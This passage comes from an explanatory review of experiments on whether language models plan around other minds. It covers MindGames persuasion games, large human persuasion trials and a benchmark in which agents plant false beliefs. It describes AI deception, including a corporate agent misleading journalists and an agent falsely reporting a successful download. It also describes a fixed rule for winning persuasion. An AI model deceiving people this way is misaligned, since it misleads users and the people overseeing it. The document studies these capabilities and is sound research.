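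Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not show why o3 behaves this way. o3 might be bad at planning over several steps or at keeping track of what it does and doesn't know. It might also be unprepared for a partner as unhelpful as the bot.

o1-preview's results suggest that much of its trouble was with asking questions. Given the menu, it found out about the bot and used what it learned in most games, so it was capable of the whole task. By contrast, GPT-4o and Llama did badly even in the revealed condition, and asking more questions didn't help them, which suggests that they couldn't work out what to say. A score in the hidden condition therefore combines two abilities, getting the information and calculating with it. Moore and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that o3 is good at calculating with the information but fails at getting it.

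But o3 asked about three-quarters as many questions as people and won about a fifth as often, so asking too few questions doesn't fully explain its losses. In the game described above, it asked too late, and a persuader can't take back a fact once the bot has it. Knowing to ask before speaking is a matter of planning under missing information, which also comes up with things that have no minds, as when a doctor orders a blood test before prescribing or an engineer measures a part before cutting another to fit.

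The rare-metals version, in which the target is a screening system, could help separate the two explanations. If o1-preview's difficulty were specific to minds, it should have done better in this version. Moore and colleagues name only the example game and the menu as raising its success, so the change of wording probably did little, though 20 games are too few to reveal a modest effect. The screening system still has hidden preferences and knowledge, so a model might treat it as another player. A better control would be a machine that both people and models have to test before adjusting. If people beat the models by the same margin there, the difference would not be about theory of mind.

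The bot's replies may also have misled the models. When o3 makes its case, the bot repeats the facts back without saying whether they have changed its preference. In ordinary conversation, someone who had just heard two reasons they disliked would usually say so. Moore and colleagues could test this explanation with a bot that states its current preference after every message. If o3 then changed course and won, that would show it can use a partner's reactions but doesn't usually ask for them.

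People also had an advantage over the models because they played up to five games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, while each model started every game with no record of any other. Moore and colleagues observe that some people learned to succeed after the first game. Someone who finds out in the first game that the bot answers questions can begin the second by asking one. The example game gave o1-preview roughly this kind of experience, and its score rose to about twice the human average. DeepSeek-R1 got the same example and did not improve, so experience is not the whole explanation. Comparing the models only with people's first games would be fairer.

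### A fixed rule that wins every game

Moore and colleagues say that their chance baseline does not rule out simple heuristics. The rules of the game allow a very simple one:

The strategy for persuading the bot is to ask what it likes, then tell it every fact that, given those likes, favours the persuader's proposal or counts against the other two, and nothing else.

In the invented game, the persuader learns that the bot likes x and y. The only fact in favour of A is that it raises x, and the only fact against a rival is that C lowers y. The persuader wins the game by telling the bot both facts.

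The rule also wins every other game, provided that the persuader follows it correctly and GPT-4o reads the messages correctly. Each fact affects the score of only one proposal, so telling the bot all the good news about A and all the bad news about B and C gives A its highest possible score and B and C their lowest. If any set of facts would make the bot choose A, this set will, and the experimenters made sure that such a set exists in every game.

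The persuader doesn't have to ask what the bot knows, because telling it something it already knows has no effect. Asking what it likes is enough to win more often than chance, although Moore and colleagues treat questions about both likes and knowledge as necessary. In one of their transcripts, a successful persuader asked the bot what it was choosing and what it liked, compared its choice with the proposal the persuader wanted, and won without asking what it knew.

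This weakens the argument that success in the hidden condition requires planning theory of mind. The rule does depend on the bot's desires, and a persuader who invented it on the spot would probably be thinking about how the bot chooses. But a short program could follow it, and so could a shop assistant who habitually asks what a customer wants and then mentions only the features that fit. The persuader never needs to represent the bot's beliefs, although the task is supposed to be about changing them.

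Changing how the bot reasons would help distinguish a persuader who plans from one following the rule. Suppose the bot assumed the worst about any effect it didn't know. Telling it that A has no effect on y would then help A, because the bot would stop assuming that A made y worse. A persuader who knew about the change and planned around it would start mentioning such facts, while one following the rule would still leave them out. The rule would also fail against a bot that, more like a person, grew suspicious on hearing only praise.

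The rule also makes the revealed scores harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues argue that winning in the revealed condition requires only associative theory of mind, because matching the target's likes to the facts is enough. They are right that matching is enough, but the hidden condition adds just one question to the same procedure. If matching is associative, the case for causal theory of mind depends on the persuader asking that question. Moore and colleagues think that asking shows the persuader has an accurate model of the target. It may, but the instructions had already told every persuader that the other player could have any preferences and might not know everything.

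The argument by Ho and colleagues that inspired the task holds that a causal model lets someone work out the effect of an action. Calling o3's revealed performance associative also fits poorly with that argument. The bot's values varied between games, and o3 usually chose facts that changed the bot's choice. It may have used a learned rule or worked out how the bot would respond, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. They do show that o3 could often use another agent's desires to choose what to say when it was told what they were.

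### Why seeing the bot's states did not help people

Before collecting the 2025 data, Moore and colleagues predicted that people would do better in the revealed condition. They did slightly worse, 22% against 29%, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.071).

The most likely reason is that people found the calculation hard in both conditions. A persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many people never fully understood the instructions. If most of those who could do the calculation also thought to ask about the bot, giving everyone the answers in advance would add few wins. The large differences between people fit this explanation, since those who understood the game won often in either condition while the rest kept losing.

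People also made poor use of the panel. In about 40% of games in both conditions, they asked about all of the bot's states, even when the answers were already on their screens. Some of these questions were requests for the bot's favourite proposal, which Moore and colleagues count as asking about everything at once. Apart from these requests, people asked less in the revealed condition, so they had noticed the difference. People may just tend to ask questions before trying to persuade someone. Asking may also have helped them, because the bot gave its answers a few at a time, while the panel showed everything together.

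Moore and colleagues first ran the two conditions at the same time, but the revealed one contained an error and they had to rerun it later. This makes the comparison less reliable, because the people who played the rerun may have differed from those who played the hidden condition.

In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues treat the lack of improvement as a sign of planning theory of mind, because an agent that can find out the states for itself should gain little from seeing them. That is reasonable for an agent that wins most of its hidden games, but people lost 71% of theirs and so had plenty of room to improve. Their lack of improvement is at least as good a sign that they were struggling with something the panel did not help with.

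People's 29% is still far above chance, and those who won every game were clearly doing something that worked. But we can't tell from the scores whether they were modelling the bot's mind, following a salesman's rule, or starting with one and switching to the other after a game or two.

### Models since o3

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of MindGames or a run on any model later than o3. Slater and colleagues cite the task but use a different one, and *The MindGames Challenge*, a 2025 competition for language-model agents, uses different games despite its similar name. The results therefore cover only models from 2024 and 2025. They also show no clear trend, since o3, the newer of the two OpenAI reasoning models, scored lower than o1-preview in both conditions.

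Moore and colleagues have published their code and data, so testing a current model would be fairly easy. Running it with and without a record of its earlier games would show how much people gained from practice. A persuader that always followed the fixed rule would be a useful second baseline, because the random one shows only what happens when the persuader isn't trying to persuade.

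## Persuading human targets without planning theory of mind

In two further experiments in the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues replaced the MindGames bot with people, who, unlike the bot, may be swayed by charm and invented statistics. They wanted to find out whether o3, which had won only 6% of its hidden games against the bot, would do better with people.

### People in the bot's place

For Experiment 2, Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people online and assigned them to be persuaders or targets, with o3 also acting as a persuader. Each target played a role with assigned values, such as liking safety, disliking fast development and not caring about public trust, and was given the partial knowledge that the bot would have had. Targets earned a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal for those values, and persuaders earned a dollar for each win. The players learned only afterwards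 whether they had been talking to a person or to o3.

This made the conversations more natural, since a target could ask questions, volunteer opinions or misunderstand. The experimenters still decided what the target was supposed to want, but they no longer knew how a message would affect the target's choice.

In Experiment 3, which had 79 participants, the targets kept their own values. Before playing, they answered a survey about whether they would like each attribute to increase or decrease, and by how much. A persuader could now try to change what the target wanted, as advertisers and campaigners do, but the target's values were now only estimates. Moore and colleagues reduced the survey answers to "likes", "dislikes" and "is indifferent to", so someone who wanted much healthier oceans and slightly richer coastal towns counted as liking both equally.

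| Persuader | Target's states | Assigned values (Experiment 2) | Own values (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden | 34% of 44 games | 37% of 57 games |
| People | Revealed | 35% of 62 games | 54% of 48 games |
| o3 | Hidden | 51% of 43 games | 43% of 23 games |
| o3 | Revealed | 66% of 35 games | 94% of 18 games |

o3 scored higher than people in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only when the states were revealed (p = 0.005 in Experiment 2 and p = 0.013 in Experiment 3). In the abstract of their first version, Moore and colleagues wrote that language models had outperformed people "across all conditions". The revised abstract claims significance only for the revealed conditions.

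Seeing the target's states did not significantly change people's scores in either experiment, or o3's score in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, it raised o3's score from 43% to 94% (p = 0.005).

### The games left out

These scores cover fewer than half the games. Moore and colleagues dropped 182 of 413 games in Experiment 2 and 224 of 422 in Experiment 3 because the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not fit the target's values. They dropped another 47 and 52 games, respectively, because the players did not finish them. Checking the first choice makes sense, since a target who fails the check may already favour the persuader's proposal or may be ignoring the values altogether, and the persuader can't have influenced who failed.

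But the check can't catch everyone who ignored the values. Suppose every target who failed it in Experiment 2 had picked one of the three proposals at random. Two-thirds of random picks fail, so the 182 failures would imply that another 91 targets passed by luck, about half of the 184 games kept. The real share is probably lower, because some of the targets who failed will have understood the task and made a mistake. If a target picks at random again at the end, the persuader wins a third of the time without persuading them. Moore and colleagues compared the scores with a baseline of 7.5%, the best a persuader can do against the bot by telling it information at random. That baseline is too low for human targets. The human persuaders' 34% and 35% in Experiment 2 may therefore reflect very little persuasion, though o3's 66% is harder to explain by random picking.

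In Experiment 3, the check removed 75% of o3's finished games but only 49% of the human persuaders'. Only a quarter of the first choices in o3's games matched the survey values, compared with the third expected from random picking. This may be partly because the software used the first available stored game when none fitted a target's answers. The two groups of targets may also have differed from the start. o3's 94% win rate is based on 17 wins in 18 games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to almost 100%.

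Moore and colleagues also reran the analysis with these games included. o3 still led in both revealed conditions, and its lead in the hidden condition of Experiment 3 became significant (p = 0.007). Its improvement from seeing the target's states was no longer significant (p = 0.127). The larger sample includes targets who may have wanted the persuader's proposal all along, so it isn't simply better evidence. o3's lead in the revealed conditions is the most reliable of the comparisons, though in Experiment 3, without the extra games, it narrowly misses significance after correcting for seven hypotheses (p = 0.051).

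### Replaying the messages to the bot

Moore and colleagues then asked whether the messages that persuaded people would have persuaded the bot. From the facts disclosed in each conversation, they worked out which proposal the bot would have chosen. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in one of the 44 games with human persuaders and one of the 43 with o3, or 2% for each. The human persuaders actually won 15 of their games, and o3 won 22.

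In the revealed games, the replay figures were 0% for people and 17% for o3. Across both conditions of Experiment 3, they were 4% for people and 12% for o3, compared with actual success rates of 45% and 66%.

GPT-4o had to find the facts in the messages, and in the spot check it missed about a quarter of the messages that disclosed one. If a win depends on two facts in separate messages, GPT-4o would miss about 40% of the wins at that rate. Correcting for this would raise 2% to less than 4%, far below the actual success rates.

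The replay doesn't show how well these persuaders would have done against the bot, because they would have talked to it differently. People facing the bot in hidden games had asked an average of 6.1 questions, while those facing a person asked 1.6 and disclosed only 1.9 facts. Persuaders who disclose so little can win over the bot only if they choose the facts almost perfectly, which evidently wasn't necessary with people.

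### Why people were easier to persuade

Human targets often reveal what they want without being asked, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. In Experiment 2, o3 won half of its hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. It asked 2.2 per revealed game, where it could already see the answers, so it wasn't using questions mainly to fill gaps in its knowledge. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 benefited more than people from talkative targets because it is good at calculating with information but bad at getting it. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because if persuaders had used what they heard to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot in the replay too.

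Ties could account for roughly half of the difference between people and the bot. When options look equally good, the bot sticks with its earlier favourite, but a person may switch to please the persuader because they lose nothing by it. In the invented game from the previous section, an obliging target would choose A after hearing just one good fact about it. Across Experiment 2, targets and the bot chose differently in 39% of games, and in about half of those (20% of all games) the two choices looked equally good on the facts disclosed.

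In the other 19% of games, the target's choice was better than the bot's once all nine effects were counted, and the bot's choice was never better than the target's. Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that o3 did not win through the targets' mistakes, but the way they built the games makes this result likely even if the targets were careless. In the invented game, the bot's first choice, C, comes last once all the facts are known. In every game, the first choice fails to beat either rival on the full facts, because moving the bot first to A and then to B takes all four hidden facts and leaves none to help C. A target who abandons the first choice for any reason, including boredom or politeness, will therefore do at least as well as a bot that keeps it.

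Persuaders also used arguments from outside the game. In one hidden game, o3 wanted the target to accept proposal B for a school menu. The target replied that A did just as much for animals and offered students more choice. o3 answered that too many options lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their food, and the target began to change their mind. The game gave o3 no information about waste, and the bot would have ignored the point. In a revealed game on the same topic, similar arguments failed with a target who kept insisting that students should have a choice.

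In Experiment 3, persuaders may also have changed what targets valued. Moore and colleagues infer this from the gap between actual and replayed success, which was wider than in Experiment 2, rising from 34 to 41 points for people and from 49 to 54 for o3. These increases are small, and errors in the survey values could produce them even if no one's values changed. Repeating the survey after the conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

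### What a win is evidence of

Moore and colleagues argue that success in persuading people is not evidence of planning theory of mind, because o3 persuaded people despite showing no planning theory of mind against the bot. The replay supports the same conclusion without relying on o3's result against the bot, which someone might doubt, perhaps because o3 lost some of its hidden games by asking too late. Even the human persuaders mostly won with messages that would not have moved a listener who responds only to relevant facts.

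The data don't support the stronger claim that o3 persuaded people *without* planning theory of mind, because the replay detects only planning that involves choosing facts to suit fixed values. In an ocean-energy game from Experiment 3, a target said that the health of the oceans mattered most, and o3 devoted its next message to reefs, kelp and biodiversity. It may have been matching a topic to familiar arguments, but it was responding to a desire the target had just expressed. Most of that message would not count in the replay.

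It is also unclear what o3 did instead. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded in Experiment 3 by giving people a large amount of information. In their statistical controls, however, the number of different facts disclosed did not clearly predict success in either experiment. Longer messages were associated with less success in Experiment 2 after controlling for the type of persuader. But o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, which makes the effects of length and persuader hard to separate.

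### Two routes and two systems

Moore and colleagues connect their results to two older theories, one about persuasion and one about how people understand minds. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed that a message can change a listener's attitude by two routes. The listener thinks hard about the argument on the central route, but relies on cues such as how confident the speaker seems or how many reasons the speaker gives on the peripheral route. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the route depends on the listener's motivation and ability to think about the message.

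On this account, o3 may have done well because its targets weren't thinking very hard. Moore and colleagues predict, but have not yet tested, that people might beat o3 at persuading more reflective listeners, since people can work out which argument suits a particular listener. This prediction is less certain than it sounds, because the two routes describe what the listener does, whereas planning theory of mind is an ability of the speaker. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a stock argument can convince someone who examines it closely. A planner might also choose flattery because she knows her listener isn't paying attention.

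The theory about understanding minds comes from Apperly and Butterfill's *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009), which proposes that people have a fast system that takes little effort but has strict limits, and a later-developing one that is flexible but demanding. The theory tries to explain why infants seem to pass some false-belief tests that three-year-olds fail, and why adults follow conversations easily even though reasoning about beliefs takes them effort in direct tests.

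Apperly and Butterfill model their proposal on how people handle numbers. Fourteen-month-olds who see one, two or three objects go into a box tend to search for them that many times, but after seeing four they tend to search only once. Adults who are too hurried or distracted to count can also judge exact numbers only up to three or four. This shared limit suggests that adults keep the infants' system and use it alongside counting. They propose looking for similar limits in tests of belief to find out which system someone is using.

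Moore and colleagues suggest that associative theory of mind corresponds to the fast system and planning theory of mind to the demanding one. This would explain why people questioned the bot, which gave them little alternative, but asked much less when they talked to other people. The correspondence is loose, though, because the fast system still tracks states resembling beliefs, using a minimal model of the mind, according to Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*. A persuader who repeats a stock argument about food waste need not track anything about the listener. The MindGames experiments also didn't measure effort. Future experiments could do so by asking persuaders to hold a string of digits in memory. If planning theory of mind takes more effort, this should reduce their success more with the bot than with people.

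### Measuring an ability that people seldom use

Moore and colleagues argue that the ability to plan around a listener's mind is worth testing even if people rarely use it when they are paid to persuade, because psychologists often learn how the mind works from tasks that nobody meets in daily life. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the name of one colour printed in another colour and have to name the colour of the ink. The false-belief task is artificial too, but it shows whether children understand that people can see the world differently.

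Moore and colleagues add that an ability may matter for learning even if adults seldom use it. A child who tries to change what her mother believes, and sees what happens, may discover shortcuts she later uses without thinking. If so, people who do well against the bot might also be better at persuading people. Moore and colleagues propose testing this by having the same people do both tasks.

Their reply is adequate for a psychologist who wants to know what people are capable of, but not for someone who wants to know how much influence a model could have, because o3's 6% against the bot doesn't indicate how well it did with people. The evidence that people seldom use the ability also comes from short chats between strangers about policies that neither had chosen to discuss. The ability may be more useful in negotiating with an opponent who volunteers nothing, which is much closer to the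 game against the bot.

### Larger persuasion trials

The strongest evidence that language models can persuade people comes from much larger trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. The models shifted these ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a canvasser.

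When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to writing about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against a model. Across all the groups of persuaders, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, and the association was about as strong for false claims as for true ones. Hearing more apparently did not make these listeners harder to persuade, whereas a persuader who tells the MindGames bot too much loses the game.

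Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims help, but one of their suggestions is that a long list is more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one of 50 possible points would move a given listener. A persuader who makes 37 of them at random will include it 74% of the time, and one who makes 12 will include it 24% of the time. Someone who finds out what the listener cares about may need to make only one. Making many points would then be a substitute for understanding the listener, and nobody could tell from the result alone which method the persuader had used.

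Hackenburg and colleagues could not isolate the effect of tailoring to the listener's mind, because they varied who did the persuading and how fast the models could write, but not what the persuader knew about the listener. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said that they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, so this comparison is not an experimental test of tailoring. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed models, which made twelve. Something other than the number of claims must have made up the difference, and adapting to the listener is one possibility.

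Other experiments have varied tailoring directly. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or school teaching. Some people read either a generic message or one written to suit their background and politics. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", which draws out the person's own conflicting beliefs and experiences. Most versions changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did not clearly beat the generic one, and the interview, in which GPT-4 asked the most questions, was often the least effective. The conversations worked no better than a single message, even though they should have made people think harder about the issue.

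*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between tailored and untargeted messages from GPT-4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76,977 people, concluded that training and prompting models to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than personalisation did. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other work in which messages matched to people's personalities or values were more persuasive than generic ones.

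Most of this research tests a weak form of tailoring, based on facts such as someone's age and party rather than on what they believe about a policy and why they object to it. Argyle and colleagues say that harder-to-obtain information might make more difference. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) makes a more revealing comparison between donation appeals written for the reader's own group, generic appeals and appeals written for the wrong group. The mismatched appeals consistently did worst, while the matched ones beat the generic ones in only one of two studies. The same method could test tailoring to beliefs. An experimenter would show a listener messages written for someone who began with the same opinion for different reasons, and see whether those messages persuaded less than ones written for the listener.

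## Changing beliefs by actions instead of talk

A persuader who can talk at length may succeed by making many claims without finding out which one mattered. Slater and colleagues instead test what they call non-conversational planning theory of mind. An agent gets a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up holding, and it has to produce them by moving objects and sending characters from room to room rather than by talking. One of their practical examples is an assistant that puts the latest flight data where its user will see it, so that he realises a friend's plane will be late. Another is a company's agent that controls what released documents reveal so that journalists keep believing no new product is coming.

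### A world that records who saw what

The rooms and characters come from ExploreToM, a story generator that Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. The program records what is physically true, what each character believes, and what each character thinks every other character believes. Each action, such as entering a room or putting an apple in a box, updates these records by fixed rules. Actions have preconditions; for example, a character must be in a room to leave it.

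Suppose Beth leaves the kitchen. Everyone in the kitchen at that moment knows that she has gone, and knows that the other witnesses know. Everyone else still believes that she is in the kitchen, and assumes that everybody believes it too.

Sclar and colleagues used the program to write test questions for language models. It applies a series of actions and then reads the answer to a question like "Where will Beth look for the apple?" from its records. When they checked 100 of these answers by hand, they agreed with 99. They also had the program search for stories that a given model got wrong, and on the hardest kind GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%. Part of the trouble had little to do with minds, since GPT-4o did worse on questions to which every character would give the same answer (37%) than on those where the characters differed (58%). It seems to have lost track of the events themselves,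 which an agent must follow to work out who saw them.

Slater and colleagues let the agent choose the events. It can bring a character or itself into a room, take either out, put an object in a container, remove it, carry it to another room, or change one of its properties, such as the temperature of a minibar. The characters go where the agent sends them and otherwise only watch. ExploreToM also has private messages, secret onlookers and people distracted by their phones, but the agent's six actions include none of these.

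### One goal of each kind

This example adds a second character to one of the practice tasks. Olivia, Liam, the agent and a laptop start in a conference room with a desk drawer and a filing cabinet. Nobody can see into either container, but anyone in the room sees what goes in.

For a true-belief goal, the laptop must be in the drawer and Olivia must believe it is there. The agent puts the laptop in the drawer. Olivia and Liam now both believe it is there, and each knows the other believes it.

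For a false-belief goal, Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the drawer when it is in the cabinet, and she must end up back in the conference room.

| Move | Laptop is in | Olivia believes | Liam believes | Liam thinks Olivia believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the laptop in the drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Send Olivia out | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Move the laptop to the cabinet | cabinet | drawer | cabinet | drawer |
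| Bring Olivia back | cabinet | drawer | cabinet | drawer |

Creating the false belief takes four moves instead of one, and of the 24 possible orders, only this one works. If the agent moves the laptop to the cabinet before sending Olivia out, she knows where the laptop is. If the agent sends her out before putting the laptop in the drawer, she never thinks it is there. The same moves leave Liam with a true belief about Olivia's false belief, and Olivia with a false one about what Liam believes. Some of the test's goals require such beliefs about beliefs.

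### How the models and people scored

There are 24 basic goals, each specifying a belief about a person's room, an object's room, an object's container or an object's property. The belief may be true, false, or one of four combinations in which a character is right or wrong about somebody else's true or false belief. Slater and colleagues combined these into 120 goals, each made of one to three basic ones, and placed every goal in five settings: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. Of the resulting 600 tasks, 160 involved only true beliefs and 440 involved at least one false belief.

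Six models and 40 people recruited online did the tasks, with each person doing 15. In a pilot, people had done unexpectedly badly on a text version like the one the models got, so the final version let them drag pictures of the characters and objects around a screen. The study excluded anyone who could not solve two easy false-belief tasks within five attempts each.

The models also took each task as a quiz. The software generated a story in which the goal came about and asked about every part of it, and a model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages for true-belief goals, and the human score for false-belief goals, follow from the variances and differences that Slater and colleagues report.

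| | True-belief goals, acting | False-belief goals, acting | False-belief goals, quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat people, and its lead came entirely from the false-belief goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significantly worse than people on those goals. The human group is not a demanding standard, since participants were paid a flat fee and had one attempt at each task, but the screening will have raised their average. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

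Gemini had the best quiz score and, apart from the two Haiku models, the worst score for planting false beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but not on the same tasks. It passed 74 tasks only when it had to act and 62 only when it was quizzed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at tasks that require acting. An agent that acts can also choose a sequence of events that is easy to follow, whereas in the quiz it has to follow a sequence it didn't choose.

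### What "less robust" measured

Slater and colleagues call GPT-5 less robust than people because its pass rate varied more across the five settings. Over all tasks, the variance was 0.0022 for GPT-5 and 0.0001 for people, so pass rates typically differed from their average by about five percentage points for GPT-5 and one for people.

On the false-belief goals alone, the variances were 0.0017 and 0.0005. Each setting had only 88 of these tasks. If GPT-5 had an independent 79.5% chance of passing each one, luck alone would produce a variance of about

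0.795 × 0.205 / 88 = 0.0019

which is slightly more than GPT-5's actual figure. The calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck, because the same 88 goals recur in every setting and some are reliably easy or hard. Even so, these results are weak evidence that the setting affected how well GPT-5 planted false beliefs. The evidence is better for true-belief goals, where its variance was 0.0098 and the same calculation gives 0.0034. A regression on all the models' results also found that they did somewhat better in the hotel and somewhat worse at the wedding than in the government building.

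Slater and colleagues think this sensitivity may mean the models rely on associations between words more than people do. That is plausible, since the goals had the same structure in every setting. But changing the setting is a mild test, because an agent could be consistent across all five settings and still fail if the characters began to form beliefs differently.

### Whether the gap is good news

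Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, as people were. Slater and colleagues call this "a positive signal for alignment efforts" (work to make AI systems do what people intend), because models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. Prolific, the research company where one of the authors works, calls the gap modest reassurance in its summary of the paper.

The worked example suggests a simpler explanation, which is that false beliefs take more moves in a stricter order. Slater and colleagues say that a false-belief goal probably demands more theory of mind because the agent has to restrict what a character sees. True beliefs take almost no extra work. Everyone starts in the same room, so an agent can achieve many true-belief goals by arranging things as the goal describes while everybody watches. This is probably how the Haiku models passed more than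 85% of the true-belief tasks, even though together they planted a false belief in only one task out of 880. Similarly, when Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random, only 5 to 9% of the questions about them had an answer that differed from the true state of the world.

The sizes of the gaps also fit this explanation better. People's pass rate fell by 34 points when the goal included a false belief, and GPT-5's by only 8. If larger gaps reflected honesty, people would be more honest than GPT-5, which is implausible. The Haiku models had the largest gaps of all, but they were just bad at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could follow a false belief in a story but had trouble creating one. In the regression, it showed no clear difference between true and false beliefs in the quiz, but when it acted, its odds of success with false beliefs were about a sixth of its odds with true ones.

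An experimenter could check whether planning explains the gap by matching true- and false-belief goals for the number of moves they need and the number of move orders that work. Another check would be a version of Zaitchik's photograph test, in which the agent has to leave a camera whose last picture shows the laptop going into the drawer while the laptop is in the cabinet. This takes the same moves in the same order as deceiving Olivia, but nobody is deceived. If models failed at it as often as they fail at deceiving her, the gap would be due to planning.

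Even a gap that survived these controls would be about what models can do, but safety also depends on what they are inclined to do. *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts Wimmer and Perner's point that a deceiver has to adopt another person's wrong belief as a sub-goal in their own plan. Slater and colleagues assign the agent the goal of creating that belief, so it never has to recognize that a false belief would be useful or decide whether to plant one. They acknowledge that their results don't show when a model would choose to deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) tests whether models tend to deceive, through actions as well as statements. In one of its examples, an agent may report that a download succeeded after its tool's output showed that the file doesn't exist.

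GPT-5's results offer little reassurance in any case. Slater and colleagues point out that its gap was much smaller than the other models' and that it planted false beliefs more reliably than people did.

### Solving the task by search

A program with no general understanding of minds could pass this test. If ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences of four moves, and a computer can run ExploreToM's rules on each one and keep a sequence that leaves Olivia believing the right thing. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by ten, but many sequences lead to the same state, and the program needs to explore each state only once.

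Computer scientists have studied such problems for years as epistemic planning, in which goals include what agents know or believe. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) explains that many of these planners limit how deeply beliefs can nest, and that some can then translate the problem into classical planning, where every goal is a plain fact. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) describes translated problems that Fast Downward, a general-purpose planning program, can solve. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that coordinate in a simulated home, gives an example in which one agent must come to know that another knows a bowl is on a table. After translation, this goal is another fact for the planner to make true, like a cabinet being open.

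This doesn't refute Ho and colleagues. By their definition, the searching program has a causal model, because its rules specify what each action does to each belief. But a programmer wrote that model, and it covers only what characters see. If Liam could telephone Olivia, someone would have to write another rule. Human subjects were also told that characters believe only what they observe, and were advised to put a character in a separate room to stop them observing anything. A subject who passes has therefore shown that it can plan with a model of how beliefs form, but may have got that model from the experimenter.

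A subject may not even need to search. The following recipe seems to cover most of the basic goals:

With A and B both watching, the planner first arranges things the way A should think B believes they are. Next, it sends A out and rearranges them the way B should actually believe they are. Then it sends B out and puts things in their final arrangement.

A model can create a simple false belief by following the plot of the Sally-Anne story, which appears many times in language models' training data. This plot is harder to apply when a task combines several goals, because events staged for one character can change what another believes. GPT-5 still passed roughly 60% of tasks that combined three, four or five goals, so it was probably doing more than repeating a single plot. Slater and colleagues acknowledge, however, that shortcuts could explain their results.

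Changing the rules would be more informative than adding goals. If the filing cabinet were made of glass, Olivia would see the laptop as soon as she came back. An agent that understood why the plan works would use an opaque container instead or keep Olivia away from the cabinet, while one that had only memorized the steps would still bring her back. This would adapt Ullman's transparent bag test by giving the subject control over what the other person sees.

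### Characters whose minds the agent doesn't know

The agent can work out everything the characters believe from the events it has arranged, so it never faces the problem o3 had in MindGames, where persuaders had to ask about hidden mental states. Giving the characters unknown beliefs at the start would not necessarily create this problem, because in this world seeing something overrides whatever a character believed before. The agent could show Olivia the laptop going into the drawer without knowing where she had thought it was.

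Uncertainty about what Olivia sees *later* would matter more. ExploreToM's secret onlookers could create this uncertainty. If Olivia might be watching the conference room through a security camera, the agent would have to check whether she is, or find a plan that works either way.

Hiding the characters' desires from the agent would change the task most. At present Olivia leaves the room because the agent sends her. Suppose instead that she goes wherever there is coffee and Liam goes wherever it is quiet, but the agent isn't told this. It would have to watch where they go, infer what they want, and then move the coffee pot to get Olivia out while Liam stays. The agent would thus have to infer desires from actions and plan actions from desires, the two uses of a single model that Ho and colleagues describe. The experimenter could score what Olivia does next, such as looking for the laptop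 in the drawer, as well as the belief the software lists for her. Slater and colleagues propose adding uncooperative characters and giving the agent a motive for its goals.

### Misleading an observer who learns

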